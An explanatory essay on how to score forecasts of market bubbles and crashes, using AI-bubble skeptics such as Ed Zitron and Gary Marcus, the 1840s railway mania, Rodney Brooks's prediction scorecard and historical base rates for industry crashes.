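# Scoring forecasts of bubbles and crashes: the record of AI skeptics and the problem of being early

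## What a crash forecast claims and why it is hard to score

A crash forecast is a prediction that the price of an asset or a class of assets, such as shares or houses, will fall a long way. The forecaster usually adds that the price should never have risen so high, and calls the rise a bubble. Somebody is nearly always making such a forecast, so when a crash comes, somebody has predicted it. Shares in AI companies fell sharply in autumn 2026, after years of warnings about an AI bubble. As with the 2007 crisis in American sub-prime mortgages (home loans to borrowers with weak credit), the question is whether the people who gave the warnings knew something or had just repeated them for long enough.

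### Falls, crashes and bubbles

A drawdown is the percentage fall from the highest price reached so far, so an index that peaks at 200 and drops to 170 has a drawdown of 15%. By market convention, that is a correction, which Morningstar's *What’s the Difference Between a Bear Market and a Correction?* defines as a fall of more than 10% but less than 20% from a recent peak. A fall of 20% or more is a bear market.

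There is no agreed standard for how far prices must fall to count as a crash. *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2018) uses a strict threshold, a drawdown of at least 40% within two years. Anyone scoring a forecast has to set the size and speed of the fall beforehand. Otherwise, a skeptic can call a 15% fall a crash while a booster calls it a healthy pause. Here, a skeptic is a commentator who publicly doubts AI's technical progress or its financial returns, and a booster is one who publicly promotes them.

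"Bubble" is harder to define, because it is a claim about what a price ought to have been. Here it means a rise in asset prices that later proves unjustified by earnings. Harford (2025), in *Are bubbles good, actually?*, gives two common definitions: prices depart from fundamental value, or people invest out of crowd psychology, afraid of missing out or hoping to sell to a greater fool. In *Speculative Asset Prices*, the economist Robert Shiller (2014) prefers a version of the second, in which news of rising prices stirs up enthusiasm that spreads from person to person like an infection. He also suspects that some of economists' disagreement about bubbles is illusory and comes from the lack of an accepted definition.

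### Can anyone identify a bubble in advance?

Eugene Fama, who shared the 2013 Nobel prize in economics with Shiller, thinks nobody has shown how to identify a bubble in advance. He developed the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices reflect all available information. His Nobel lecture, *Two Pillars of Asset Pricing* (2013), defines a bubble as an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline". Under this definition, if no one can predict the decline, calling the rise a bubble is hindsight.

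Fama pressed the point in a 2016 debate filmed by Chicago Booth Review. The behavioral economist Richard Thaler proposed that a bubble exists when prices exceed a rational valuation. "That's great, but what's the test of that?" Fama replied. Thaler gave one clear example, an investment fund with the ticker symbol CUBA, which owned nothing in Cuba. Its shares had traded for years at 10 to 15% less than the value of its assets, which anyone could look up. When President Obama announced that he would relax relations with Cuba, the shares jumped to 70% more than the assets, whose value had not changed. Fama called it an anecdote, and Thaler conceded that in something like the housing market, people can only suspect a bubble, not prove one. The same is true of shares in a fast-growing technology company, because their value depends on profits the company has not yet made.

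Greenwood and colleagues avoided the difficulty by setting aside the question of value and testing whether prices later fell. They found all 40 cases since 1928 in which a US industry's shares had at least doubled in two years and had also beaten the wider market by 100 percentage points. In 21 of them, the industry crashed, by the 40% definition, within the next two years, which is far above the ordinary rate for an industry.

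Fama was still partly right. On average, the 40 industries gained 7% in the year after the run-up and broke even over two years, because the ones that kept rising offset the ones that crashed. Health-sector shares, for example, doubled between April 1976 and April 1978, then rose by more than 65% a year for another three years. So a steep rise is a fairly good sign that a crash has become more likely, but a poor signal to sell. Much of the dispute comes from confusing the question of whether a crash is more likely with the question of whether to sell.

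A testable definition sometimes gives the wrong answer about bubbles. An industry that loses 20% a year for four years ends up 59% down, yet it doesn't meet the test because it loses only 36% in any two-year period. The test can also mistake a crash for a bubble. British railway shares soared in the 1830s and then collapsed, but prices recovered, and the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko, who has studied the period closely, told Harford that investors who held on did well in the end. Claims that prices crashed and that there was a bubble therefore need separate evidence, and only the claim about the crash can be settled quickly.

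Some people think value can be estimated. Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, argues that investors in the larger railway mania of the 1840s had trustworthy figures showing that demand would fall short. If he is right, a careful person could have identified the bubble at the time, on better grounds than a steep price chart.

### The five parts of a forecast

Even after a crash has been defined, a forecast of one combines several claims: a direction (the fall will happen), a timing, a size, a cause and a stated confidence. A forecast can be right on some of these and wrong on others.

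Suppose an index of air-taxi shares is at 100 in January 2030. A columnist writes that month that she is 90% sure it will fall by half from its peak by the end of 2031, because passengers will not pay the fares. Passengers keep paying the fares, and the index climbs to 180 in the middle of 2032. Then a battery fire grounds the fleets, and by the end of March 2033 the index is down to 99.

| Part | Her forecast | What happened | Result |
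|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | A heavy fall | A heavy fall | Right |
| Timing | By the end of 2031 | March 2033 | Wrong by 15 months |
| Size | 50% from the peak | 45% from the peak | Close, but short |
| Cause | Passengers refuse the fares | A battery fire | Wrong |
| Stated confidence | 90% | No such fall by her date | A 90% forecast that failed |

She predicted the air-taxi crash, but nearly everything else she wrote was mistaken. A reader who sold on the day the column ran and bought back at the bottom would have saved 1%.

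A correct forecast that shares will fall is worth little on its own, since almost any share index falls heavily sooner or later. The forecast should also get the cause right, which people tend to forget after a crash. In 1848 the pamphleteer Arthur Smith claimed in *The Bubble of the Age* that British railways made no profits and paid dividends out of money raised from new investors. Railway shares were collapsing at the time, and Smith often gets the credit for deflating them. But Odlyzko (2012), in *The Railway Mania*, shows that his explanation was wrong. If Smith had been right, dividends would have vanished when new investment dried up in the early 1850s, but on the major lines they only shrank. The companies had built too much, at too high a cost. Someone who trusted Smith's reasoning would have looked for fraud in the next boom and might have missed the overbuilding.

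In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, the programmer Dan Luu makes the same distinction between results and reasons. Zitron is a technology columnist and one of the best-known people calling AI a bubble. Luu writes that a forecaster can have sensible reasons for a prediction that turns out wrong, or can be correct every time for reasons that are all wrong. He also attaches a confidence level to his own predictions so that he can check later how well the levels match the results. Most commentators give no number, so a scorer has to infer one from their wording.

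### Two claims that skeptics often make together

AI skeptics often predict both that the technology will not improve or be useful and that the money invested in it will not pay off. In *The Subprime AI Crisis* (September 2024), Zitron wrote that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, "have effectively plateaued" and that the AI boom "will ultimately collapse".

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus connects the two claims. He writes that AI systems cannot be reliable without world models (roughly, an internal picture of how things work), and that profits are limited without reliability. He expects the boom to unwind once people understand this. Fortune (2025) dates his warnings about the limits of language models to 2019, but his warnings about a possible bubble to 2023. Scoring his bubble forecast from 2019 would therefore date it four years too early.

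The argument is reasonable, but the financial claim can be true when the technology claim is false. Britain's railways in the 1840s are the standard example. As the economist Paul Krugman notes, the enthusiasts were right about what the technology could do, and many investors lost heavily anyway. Odlyzko gives the figures. Miles of railway in service rose from 2,240 in 1844 to 6,890 in 1851, while annual revenue per mile fell from £3,280 to £2,220. The industry's total revenue therefore roughly doubled, from about £7 million to about £15 million, so the public plainly wanted railways. Meanwhile the best-known index of railway shares fell 64%, from 167.9 in mid-1845 to 60.5 at the end of 1849.

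Investors lost money because the new railway lines cost more and earned less than promoters had forecast. Promoters told them that a new line would cost about £20,000 a mile and bring in about £2,000 a mile each year, or £10 for every £100 spent. Actual costs were 50 to 100% higher, and revenue on the new lines was £1,000 to £1,500 a mile. That is £2.50 to £5 a year for every £100 spent, before deducting the cost of running the trains.

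Competition can do the same damage even when a technology delivers everything its promoters hoped for. Rivals copy a good idea, prices fall, and customers get the benefit. Harford cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovating companies in the US kept 3.7% of the value of their new ideas between 1948 and 2001, while the rest went to others, mostly consumers. If AI follows that pattern, it could be very good for society and a terrible investment. The dot-com boom of the late 1990s went much this way. Kelsey Piper writes in The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot* that the internet turned out even bigger than people had imagined, but Pets.com failed before that happened.

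Odlyzko himself told Harford that he is unimpressed by the comparison between AI and railways, because people at least understood how railways worked and what they were for. Even if the two differ, the railway example shows that evidence for one claim is not evidence for the other. A crash in AI companies' shares would not show that the models had stopped improving. Luu argues that even if OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies, both became worthless, the changes that follow from existing models would still happen, and other people would get rich from them.

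In The Argument's reconstruction, Zitron argued in 2024 that AI companies would run out of investors' money unless their products got much better soon. The products did get much better, which removed the main support for his financial claim but did not refute it. A skeptic can still argue that today's customers are too few to pay for all the data centers under construction.

### "A stopped clock" and "early, not wrong"

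When a crash follows years of warnings, two ready-made verdicts on the forecaster compete.

One objection to crediting a correct crash forecast is that the forecaster would have said the same thing whatever the facts were, so being right shows no insight, just as a stopped clock is right twice a day. Fama made a version of this argument to the public radio station WNIN (2013). He said that after each crash the media "finds somebody who predicted it, and that person gets anointed", and nobody goes back through the earlier predictions to ask whether it was luck. Shiller is famous for predicting both the dot-com and housing crashes. Fama said he would be convinced if Shiller could predict the next ten bubbles, and Shiller thought he probably could if he lived long enough.

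To prove this charge, a critic needs the forecaster's full list of warnings, including those from years when nothing happened. The critic must show that the warnings did not change as the evidence changed, and that they came true no more often than the base rate, the frequency of crashes in comparable past cases. The charge fails against someone who gave one or two dated warnings and was otherwise quiet. As Shiller's joke also suggests, big crashes are so rare that one career seldom includes enough of them to tell whether a forecaster was skilled or lucky.

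The other verdict is that the forecaster was early, not wrong. On this view, he saw correctly that the boom could not last and missed only the date, which nobody can predict. This defense has some merit. In the 21 crashes that Greenwood and colleagues studied, prices peaked on average six months after the run-up first met their definition, and rose another 30% on the way, so even a correct warning will usually look foolish for a while. But they chose a two-year limit partly so that nobody could call a bubble in 1996 and claim vindication in 2000.

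A crash forecast can fairly be called "early" only if the crash is about the size forecast and happens for roughly the reason given. The delay must also be short relative to the forecaster's own horizon (the period within which the forecast had to come true), and someone who acted on the warning should have ended up better off than someone who ignored it.

Richard Cort's warnings about railways show what happens without such conditions. In the 1830s he published pamphlets arguing that railways were financial failures that falsified their accounts, but the lines of that decade eventually rewarded their investors. He was silent during the much bigger mania of the 1840s. In 1849, after the railway magnate George Hudson's frauds were exposed, Cort published a new pamphlet and, as Odlyzko recounts, declared his old warnings vindicated.

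Some failed forecasts cannot be excused as early. A friend of Luu's noticed people saying "Zitron isn't wrong, he's just early!" in discussions of Zitron's statements that AI models would not improve after 2023. The models did improve, so those statements were wrong, whatever happens later. Forecasts without a date are hard to score because they have no deadline to miss. Luu quotes Zitron as having decided that "it isn’t super useful to attach things to time", after which Zitron made fewer dated predictions.

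### The order of scoring

A scorer needs a procedure for choosing between the two verdicts, and it must be the same for skeptics and boosters. The scorer should interpret the forecast before considering the outcome, because someone who starts from the outcome will tend to find a reading of the forecast that fits it.

1. Collect the forecaster's dated statements on the subject, misses included.
2. Separate the claims about technology from the claims about money.
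3. Rewrite each one as an event that either happens or does not, with a size and a horizon, and note the stated cause and confidence.
4. Look up the base rate for that event over that horizon.
5. Check whether the event has happened. If it has not, and the horizon has not ended, mark the forecast as open and leave it unscored.
6. Score the probability and the date together, and compare the result with what the base rate alone would have earned.
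7. If the crash came late, compare the price afterwards with the price on the day of the warning.
8. Compare the cause the forecaster gave with what actually happened.
9. Only then decide how far to trust the same person's next forecast.

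## Turning commentary into claims that can be scored

Very little commentary on AI and markets is specific enough to score as written. At the start of 2025, Marcus published 25 predictions for the year, including that 2025 "could well be the year" in which the valuations of major AI companies started to fall. That is more specific than most, but he didn't say which companies he meant or how far their valuations had to fall, and "could well be" might mean 30% or 70%. Someone has to fill those gaps before looking at share prices.

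### Choosing what to read

The first step is to choose the forecasters, because people tend to look up the ones who became famous for a correct call. *The track record of futurists seems fine* describes a way to avoid this bias by examining the predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who thought a lot about the future but became famous for their science fiction rather than for being right. A scorer of AI bubble forecasts could likewise include every columnist who wrote regularly about AI companies in a given year, well before any crash.

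Next the scorer decides which publications and dates to cover, and whether interviews and social media posts count. For *Are Talking Heads Blowing Hot Air?*, Donaldson, Doubleday and colleagues, a group of Hamilton College students, graded predictions that American politicians and columnists made between September 2007 and December 2008. They numbered each columnist's articles by date and used a random number generator to pick 20. Television guests made fewer predictions, so the students covered all of each guest's appearances, up to 20. They replaced anyone who made fewer than five testable predictions. The final sample was 472 predictions by 26 people, according to Poynter's *Claim Krugman top prognosticator Cal Thomas worst*.

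Scorers who don't take a random sample of a forecaster's statements usually search for memorable quotations, and admirers will do this very differently from critics. A random sample can miss the forecaster's most important call, but the scorer can grade that call separately as long as readers know it was picked by hand.

### From a sentence to a claim

The scorer records each prediction's date, event, threshold, horizon and stated confidence. Much of this information is usually missing, as it is from Marcus's prediction about valuations.

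| Item | What Marcus wrote | What the scorer must add |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Start of 2025 | Nothing |
| Event | Valuations of major AI companies start to fall | A list of companies |
| Threshold | None | A size, such as 20% below the previous high |
| Horizon | During 2025 | Nothing |
| Confidence | "Could well be", under the heading "medium confidence" | A probability, such as 50% |

Claims about private companies can be hard to score because a private company gets a new valuation only when it raises money or someone sells a stake. A scorer may have to wait a long time for a price.

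Another prediction on the same list is much easier to score. Marcus had made a bet with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, about a set of tasks that AI might learn to do. Marcus predicted that no single system would solve more than four of them by the end of 2025. Anyone can check that, and Marcus would have had to accept the result.

Each claim in a compound prediction needs its own entry, but splitting can give forecasters easy points. The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that by 2009 intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer who graded him marked the first half false and the second half true, so Kurzweil got half credit for predicting that local roads would mostly stay the same. Counting the sentence once would be fairer, because the second half only limits the first.

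A scorer can mistakenly count one error several times. If three predictions can come true only when a fourth does, a single wrong assumption produces four misses. Repeated forecasts cause the same problem, because a columnist who predicts a crash every week for three years hasn't made 150 independent forecasts. Donaldson and colleagues flagged repeats and left out conditional predictions whose condition was never met.

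A single event can also settle many predictions at once. Ed Rendell, Chuck Schumer and Nancy Pelosi all finished in the students' top group, largely because they were Democrats who predicted Democratic victories in a year when Democrats won. A sell-off in AI shares would similarly raise the scores of AI skeptics, and a year of rising prices would raise those of boosters.

### Near-certain and untestable claims

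In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus counted 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct. They included two that hardly anyone would have bet against: that copyright lawsuits over generative AI would continue, and that AI would replace less than 10% of the workforce within the year.

Near-certain predictions inflate a forecaster's hit rate. Suppose she makes 20 predictions. Fifteen are close to certain and all come true, but only one of the five risky ones does. Her hit rate is 80% overall and 20% on the risky predictions. Market forecasts have a milder version of this problem, because shares rise more often than they fall. In CXO Advisory's grades of stock market commentators, bullish calls scored 62% on stance alone, and bearish ones 23%. So a bear who is right 35% of the time may know more than a bull who is right 60% of the time.

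The scorer should therefore set near-certain claims aside before grading. The scorer should also report how many were set aside, because a hostile scorer could use this rule to throw out real successes. A reasonable test for keeping a claim is whether a prominent person or a prediction market took the other side at the time. Marcus also predicted that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at almost everything, would not arrive in 2025. That prediction passes the test, even though it looks easy now, because Elon Musk had said in April 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. The prediction about lawsuits fails the test and should be set aside.

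Some scorers prefer to keep every claim and weight it by difficulty. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) does this for a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, later an OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2021 about the next five years of AI. Each prediction gets 0 to 2 points for correctness, multiplied by a difficulty of 1 to 5, where 1 means people generally knew it already and 5 means there was no trend to go on. A correct but obvious prediction earns 2 points out of a possible 10. Kokotajlo got 19 of 35 predictions completely right and averaged 3.37 points. Asimov averaged 2.50 on the same scale, but he was predicting an average of 36 years ahead. One weakness of the scale is that it gives extra points for bold predictions that come true but no extra penalty for rash ones that fail.

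The way forecasts are weighted can change how forecasters rank. CXO Advisory's original study of 68 market forecasters counted all their forecasts equally. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues regraded the forecasts, weighting each one by its time frame and specificity. Mathematical Investor's *How accurate are market forecasters?* explains that "the market will be volatile in the next few days" counts for less than a forecast of a correction. According to LeCompte, in *Guru Re-grades*, the new weights lowered the accuracy scores of 62% of the forecasters and raised the rest, and the average forecaster moved 4.6 places in the ranking.

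A claim that nothing could prove false can't be scored, however it is weighted. In 2023 Marcus predicted that people might someday see OpenAI as the WeWork of AI, a reference to the office-rental company whose valuation collapsed. Because he said "might" and "someday", no outcome could refute the prediction, and when he reviewed it at the end of 2024, he could say only that it had not been confirmed. The scorer should leave such statements ungraded but count them, because a commentator who makes 40 of them for every testable claim has a poor record, even if the testable claims are accurate.

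### Claims with no deadline

Some claims have no deadline, such as Zitron's prediction that the AI boom "will ultimately collapse". For these, the scorer can choose several horizons in advance and report the result at each. Zitron published his prediction in September 2024, so the one-year and two-year horizons have already ended, and the three-year and five-year horizons end in September 2027 and September 2029.

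One horizon isn't enough, because a supporter or a critic of the forecaster would report only the result that suited them. Suppose the air-taxi columnist had written in January 2030 only that a crash was coming, and the scorer took that to mean a fall of at least 40% from the peak. She would be wrong after one year and after two, but right after five, because the index fell 45% between mid-2032 and March 2033.

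A forecast that allows five years is easier to get right than one that allows two, so it should earn less credit if it comes true. The same rules should apply to AI boosters. The claim that "AI will pay for itself in the end" has no deadline, so a booster, like a skeptic who gives no date, can keep waiting for it to come true.

### Putting a number on "inevitable"

"Inevitable" should mean 100%, but few people who use it are that certain. Readers disagree even more about weaker phrases. In 1951, CIA analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favor, but learned that a reader at the State Department had assumed much lower odds. When he asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase with him what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Kent described this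 in his 1964 essay, *Words of Estimative Probability*, and proposed fixed numerical meanings for such phrases, including about 93% for "almost certain".

Donaldson and colleagues made a dictionary for the same purpose, which rated predictive words from 1 (no chance) to 5 (certain), with 3 for a hedge. When a new word came up, each student analyst rated it and the group used the average. In the final score, however, they counted only which way a prediction leaned, so "probably" and "certainly" scored the same.

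The probability assigned to a word like "inevitable" can decide whether a commentator scores better than someone who always says 50%. Suppose a commentator calls ten events inevitable, each with a clear deadline, and seven of them happen. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and somebody who says 50% every time scores 0.25. The commentator scores 0.30 if "inevitable" is read as 100%, and 0.22 if it is read as 80%.

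| Probability for "inevitable" | Calculation | Brier score | Compared with always saying 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.7 × 0.01² + 0.3 × 0.99² | 0.294 | Worse |
| 90% | 0.7 × 0.10² + 0.3 × 0.90² | 0.250 | The same |
| 80% | 0.7 × 0.20² + 0.3 × 0.80² | 0.220 | Better |

So the commentator can score worse or better than a coin flip on the same ten statements with the same results, depending on the dictionary. A scorer should fix the dictionary before checking outcomes, use it for skeptics and boosters alike, and repeat the calculation with a higher and a lower number. If the verdict changes, the scorer should report that it depends on what the commentator meant.

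Someone who calls a crash inevitable without giving a date has put the probability that it will happen eventually near 100%, but hasn't said how likely it is within two years. A scorer who records 99% for the two-year horizon is inventing a forecast. It is better to leave the probability blank at short horizons and report only whether the crash happened.

### Rodney Brooks's annual scorecard

Forecasters can avoid most of this by writing scorable claims from the start. On January 1, 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published a long list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and human spaceflight. He promised to grade them every January until 2050, when he will be 95. Each prediction has one of three labels. "NET 2028" means the event will happen no earlier than 2028, "BY 2028" means it will happen by then, and "NIML" means it will not happen in his lifetime, which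 he defines as before 2050.

He nearly added a prediction of when Bitcoin would fall to $200. It cost about $13,000 at the time, which seemed insane to him. He left the prediction out because he had no expertise in the subject and because a market that already made no sense to him might stay that way.

As the years pass, Brooks colors each date to show whether it was accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic. In 2025 he added a category called "hemming and hawing", for things that look like an event he said would take much longer but aren't what companies had promised. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concludes that his predictions "held up pretty well", though overall he was a little too optimistic. For instance, some people called him a pessimist for saying that electric cars would not reach 30% of US sales before 2027. The share in 2025 was under 8.5%. He had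 also said that the next big thing in AI would emerge between 2023 and 2027 from work already published. That fits large language models well, though he admits he had no idea it would be them.

Critics of Brooks's grading focus mostly on Waymo, Google's driverless taxi company. Brooks predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo had a service that "looks and feels like this" in San Francisco, but he hedged on whether it counted because remote staff help the cars when they get stuck. One critic in the Hacker News discussion *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025) replied that Brooks's bar was so ambiguous that probably nothing Waymo did would meet it. Another said that a credible scorecard belongs on a third-party platform.

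Brooks has a case, because in 2018 companies were promising cars that needed no human help, and Waymo's cars still ask for it. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, so many of them requested human confirmation at dark traffic lights that they blocked intersections. But anyone who used his prediction to guess when they could hail a car with nobody at the wheel would have been wrong by years. The 2018 text didn't define "driverless", and Brooks settled the ambiguity in his own favor, so a neutral scorer should at least record the prediction as disputed.

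His strict grading sometimes counts against him. He expected conversational systems with long-term context to be in use by 2025, and marks himself as too optimistic because language models lack a proper lasting memory. A more lenient grader could point to the memory features of current chatbots and call the prediction correct.

The bigger problem is the "no earlier than" label. A prediction of this type fails only if the event comes early, so it still counts as accurate if the event comes 50 years late or never. In mid-2026, Brooks, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, graded seven predictions before their dates had arrived. Six were "no earlier than" claims, and he marked them all correct. The seventh, a "by" claim that tourist flights to the edge of space would run more than once a week by 2026, failed. He now calls his dates for people on Mars wildly optimistic, yet expects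 to mark them "not wrong". The dates are right in the narrow sense, but a reader who took 2032 as his best guess for humans living off cargo on Mars would have been misled.

Ambitious technology usually arrives late, so skeptics who predict delay often have the easier side of the bet. Predicting a crash in AI shares is harder, because the crash has to happen by some date, and the booster can win if nothing happens.

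### The inversion test

In March 2024 Marcus posted seven short predictions for the year. He later called all seven "pretty much right on the money", with a possible caveat for one. At his request, Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, graded them again and gave him 3.25 out of 7.

Habryka's inversion test was to write down the opposite of each prediction and ask which version fit the facts better. This is useful for vague claims because the scorer has to say what a miss would have looked like. For example, "price wars" sounds true of nearly any industry, so the scorer has to describe a year without them. Among the terms on the list, GPT-4 was OpenAI's leading model in 2023, a moat is a lasting advantage over competitors, and hallucinations are facts that a model makes up.

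| Prediction for 2024 | Marcus | Habryka, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 7–10 models at GPT-4's level | Right: there are many | 0.35: more than 20, from over 10 companies |
| No massive advance (no GPT-5, or a disappointing one) | Right, with a possible asterisk for OpenAI's o3 | 0: reasoning models were a massive advance |
| Price wars | Right | 1 |
| Very little moat for anyone | Right | 0.8: unclear, since the leading companies stayed the same |
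| No robust solution to hallucinations | Right | 1 |
| Modest lasting corporate adoption | Right: far less than most people expected | 0: among the fastest adoptions in US history |
| Modest profits, split 7–10 ways | Right: modest at best, apart from chip makers | 0.1: Nvidia's profits were enormous |
| Total | 7 | 3.25 |

The two men agree almost entirely about what happened in 2024. They disagree about what Marcus had predicted.

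The claim about an advance is the hardest to settle. OpenAI did not release GPT-5 that year, and Marcus says that was his explicit yardstick. The prediction was risky, because in January 2024 one prediction market gave a 76% chance of GPT-5 arriving before 2025. But his main claim was "no massive advance", and he mentioned GPT-5 only in brackets after it. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, appeared in 2024 and did far better than GPT-4 at mathematics and programming. Full marks are too generous because the main claim was false, but Habryka's zero is harsh, and he later accepted that 0.2 would also be fair.

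Marcus has the better argument on profits. "Split 7–10 ways" echoes his figure for the number of models, so he was most likely talking about the companies that make them, and most of those companies were losing money. The claim also shows a weakness in the test, because "modest profits" has two opposites. Habryka's inversion was that returns would be either very low or very high, so heavy losses would count against Marcus, but Marcus treats them as confirmation. A scorer who uses the test has to check that the forecaster would accept the opposite as a miss.

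Marcus was wrong about the number of models. The real number was at least twice his upper limit, though a forecast of "seven or more" would have been correct. Readers disagreed about whether his adoption forecast meant that adoption would be modest and would last, or that only a modest part of it would last. The second version cannot be graded after one year.

If Marcus gets full marks on GPT-5 and on profits, and Habryka's other grades stand, his total rises from 3.25 to 5.15. The increase comes entirely from reading two phrases differently. A commenter on Habryka's review suggested that Marcus could have predicted that no publicly released system would improve on GPT-4 as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. That wording would have avoided most of the argument, and the commenter thought the prediction would have been right.

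### Who does the grading

Most published track records come from either the forecaster or a critic. Brooks and Marcus grade themselves, while Luu, who reviewed Zitron's record, disagrees with him about AI. Forecasters can grade themselves much more favorably than others do, as Kurzweil did. For *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) asked volunteers to grade 172 of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009. Among nine volunteers whom Armstrong recruited directly, 42% of verdicts were true or weakly true. In a second group, recruited through a volunteering site, 30% were. Kurzweil counted 102 of 108 predictions as correct or, in another version, 127 of 147. His totals differ from Armstrong's because the two men divided the text into predictions differently.

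Grading by opponents isn't a full solution, since they and the forecaster may honestly disagree about what was obvious at the time. Marcus's forecast of 7 to 10 models at GPT-4's level seemed timid to people who followed chip production, because they expected dozens. Marcus remembers that there were only about two at the time, and that his number surprised people. It helps to have one grader from each side and to publish both sets of marks.

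Two graders should work separately before they compare notes, as the Hamilton students did. Simple agreement between them can mislead because some of it happens by chance. If each marks 80 of 100 claims as true, they would agree on about 68 by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. If the two graders agree on 84 claims, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5.

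Hindsight bias is harder to remove. Once shares have fallen, a vague warning reads like a precise one, and a risky prediction looks obvious. One person can rewrite the claims from the original text, preferably with the forecaster's name removed, while another looks up the outcomes. This works well for obscure predictions but badly for the autumn of 2026, because everyone who might do the rewriting knows what happened to AI shares.

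Language models could do much of this work, and there is already a machine-graded set of Marcus's claims. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* includes an early trial with o3-mini, a small OpenAI model from January 2025. The model extracted 29 predictions from Kokotajlo's text, of which the human evaluator accepted 23, and it found two that the evaluator had missed. But it also merged separate predictions, made up dates and graded a prediction for 2030 as if the year had already passed. Its correctness scores, on a scale of 0 to 2, differed from the human's by 0.75 on average. The model had no web search, and current models are far more capable, so those error rates are out of date.

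Better models don't remove the conflict of interest when the claims are about language models. A company that trains a model has a stake in whether people believe its products are improving or its shares are overpriced. The direction in which this would bias the grades is hard to guess, since the training text also contains years of arguments by skeptics. A scorer can use models from several companies, hide the forecaster's name and have people check a random sample of the grades. The scorer can also use the inversion test, submitting each claim and its opposite in separate sessions and throwing out the grades whenever a model marks both as true.

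## Choosing the benchmark: how often booms end in crashes

A correct crash forecast is impressive only if the historical record made the crash look unlikely. Suppose the air-taxi columnist had given a 90% chance that her index would fall by at least 40% within two years, and it did. Shares in a typical US industry fall that much about 14% of the time, so she would seem to have known something. But if air-taxi shares had just doubled while the rest of the market stayed flat, the historical rate would have been about 50%, and she would deserve much less credit. The benchmark has to cover the same event over the same period as the forecast, and use only what people knew on the day of the warning.

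### Industries after a steep rise

The most useful base rates for AI shares come from the run-ups that Greenwood and colleagues collected, because AI is a group of related companies and not a whole stock market. Besides the 40 US industries that doubled, they studied smaller and larger run-ups, and sectors in other countries from 1987 to 2012. They used the same 40% definition of a crash throughout. A run-up counted only if the rise reached the required size both outright and relative to the market.

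| Rise over two years | US run-ups | Share that crashed | Foreign run-ups | Share that crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 168 | 20% | 237 | 36% |
| 75% | 77 | 36% | 153 | 42% |
| 100% | 40 | 53% | 107 | 50% |
| 125% | 21 | 76% | 74 | 53% |
| 150% | 15 | 80% | 51 | 67% |
| Any two-year period | – | 14% | – | 24% |

The counts overstate the number of independent cases. Cars, chemicals, electrical equipment and utilities all boomed in 1928 and 1929 and crashed together, and several of the later cases were part of the dot-com boom. Grouped by date, the 21 US crashes fall into about eight episodes. The foreign figures come mostly from the years after 1995, so the worldwide crashes of 2000 and 2008 have a large effect on them.

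Greenwood and colleagues found that industries that had doubled crashed much more often than equally volatile industries that had not. Volatility therefore doesn't explain the whole pattern, although volatile industries are more likely both to double and to crash. Only 18% of the US run-ups led to another boom, which the researchers defined as a further gain, within two years, of 40% over the return on safe government bills.

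### Why other studies find fewer crashes

Goetzmann's *Bubble Investing* (2015) reached a much less alarming conclusion from 3,514 yearly returns on national stock markets since 1900. In 58 cases, a market at least doubled in a calendar year, after inflation. In four of those cases (6.9%) the market halved the next year, and in another four it doubled again. Within five years, 17% had halved and 22% had doubled. Goetzmann also tried a less strict definition of a boom, a doubling over three years, which includes the American booms of the 1920s and 1990s. After these booms, 4.6% of markets halved within a year and 9.8% within five years, only slightly more than the 8.4% that halved within five years of any three-year period. Goetzmann thinks people overestimate the danger because they remember the few booms that ended badly.

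Most of the gap between 53% and 6.9% comes from the definition of a crash. Greenwood and colleagues measure the fall from the highest price reached, while Goetzmann measures it from the price at the end of the boom year and requires a fall of half. US computer hardware shares, for instance, first met the run-up test in March 1999, rose another 113% and then lost 68%. In March 2001 they were 32% below their March 1999 price, so the episode is a crash by the first definition but not by the second.

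Greenwood and colleagues list the later returns of all 40 industries, so Goetzmann's definition can be applied to their cases. Two of the 40 (5%) had halved one year after the run-up, which is close to his 6.9%, and eight had halved after two years. A scorer should choose the definition that fits the forecast. "AI shares will crash" should be scored by the fall from the peak, and "sell now or lose half your money" by the fall from the price when the forecast was made.

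Researchers still disagree about what a boom predicts. Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler (2026), in *Bubbles, Booms and Crashes in the US Stock Market 1792-2024*, extended the industry data to 2024 and added a separate set from 1871 to 1938. In both sets, prices were roughly flat on average after a boom, as Greenwood and colleagues had found. But when an industry's stock prices had doubled within 12 months, another boom and a crash both became more likely. On this view, a boom mainly predicts large price movements in either direction.

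Since 1926, an industry's returns in the year after a boom have been unusually low in absolute terms but not relative to other shares, because the whole market tended to do badly too. This record gives some support to a forecast that AI shares will fall after a boom, but very little to a forecast that they will do worse than the rest of the market.

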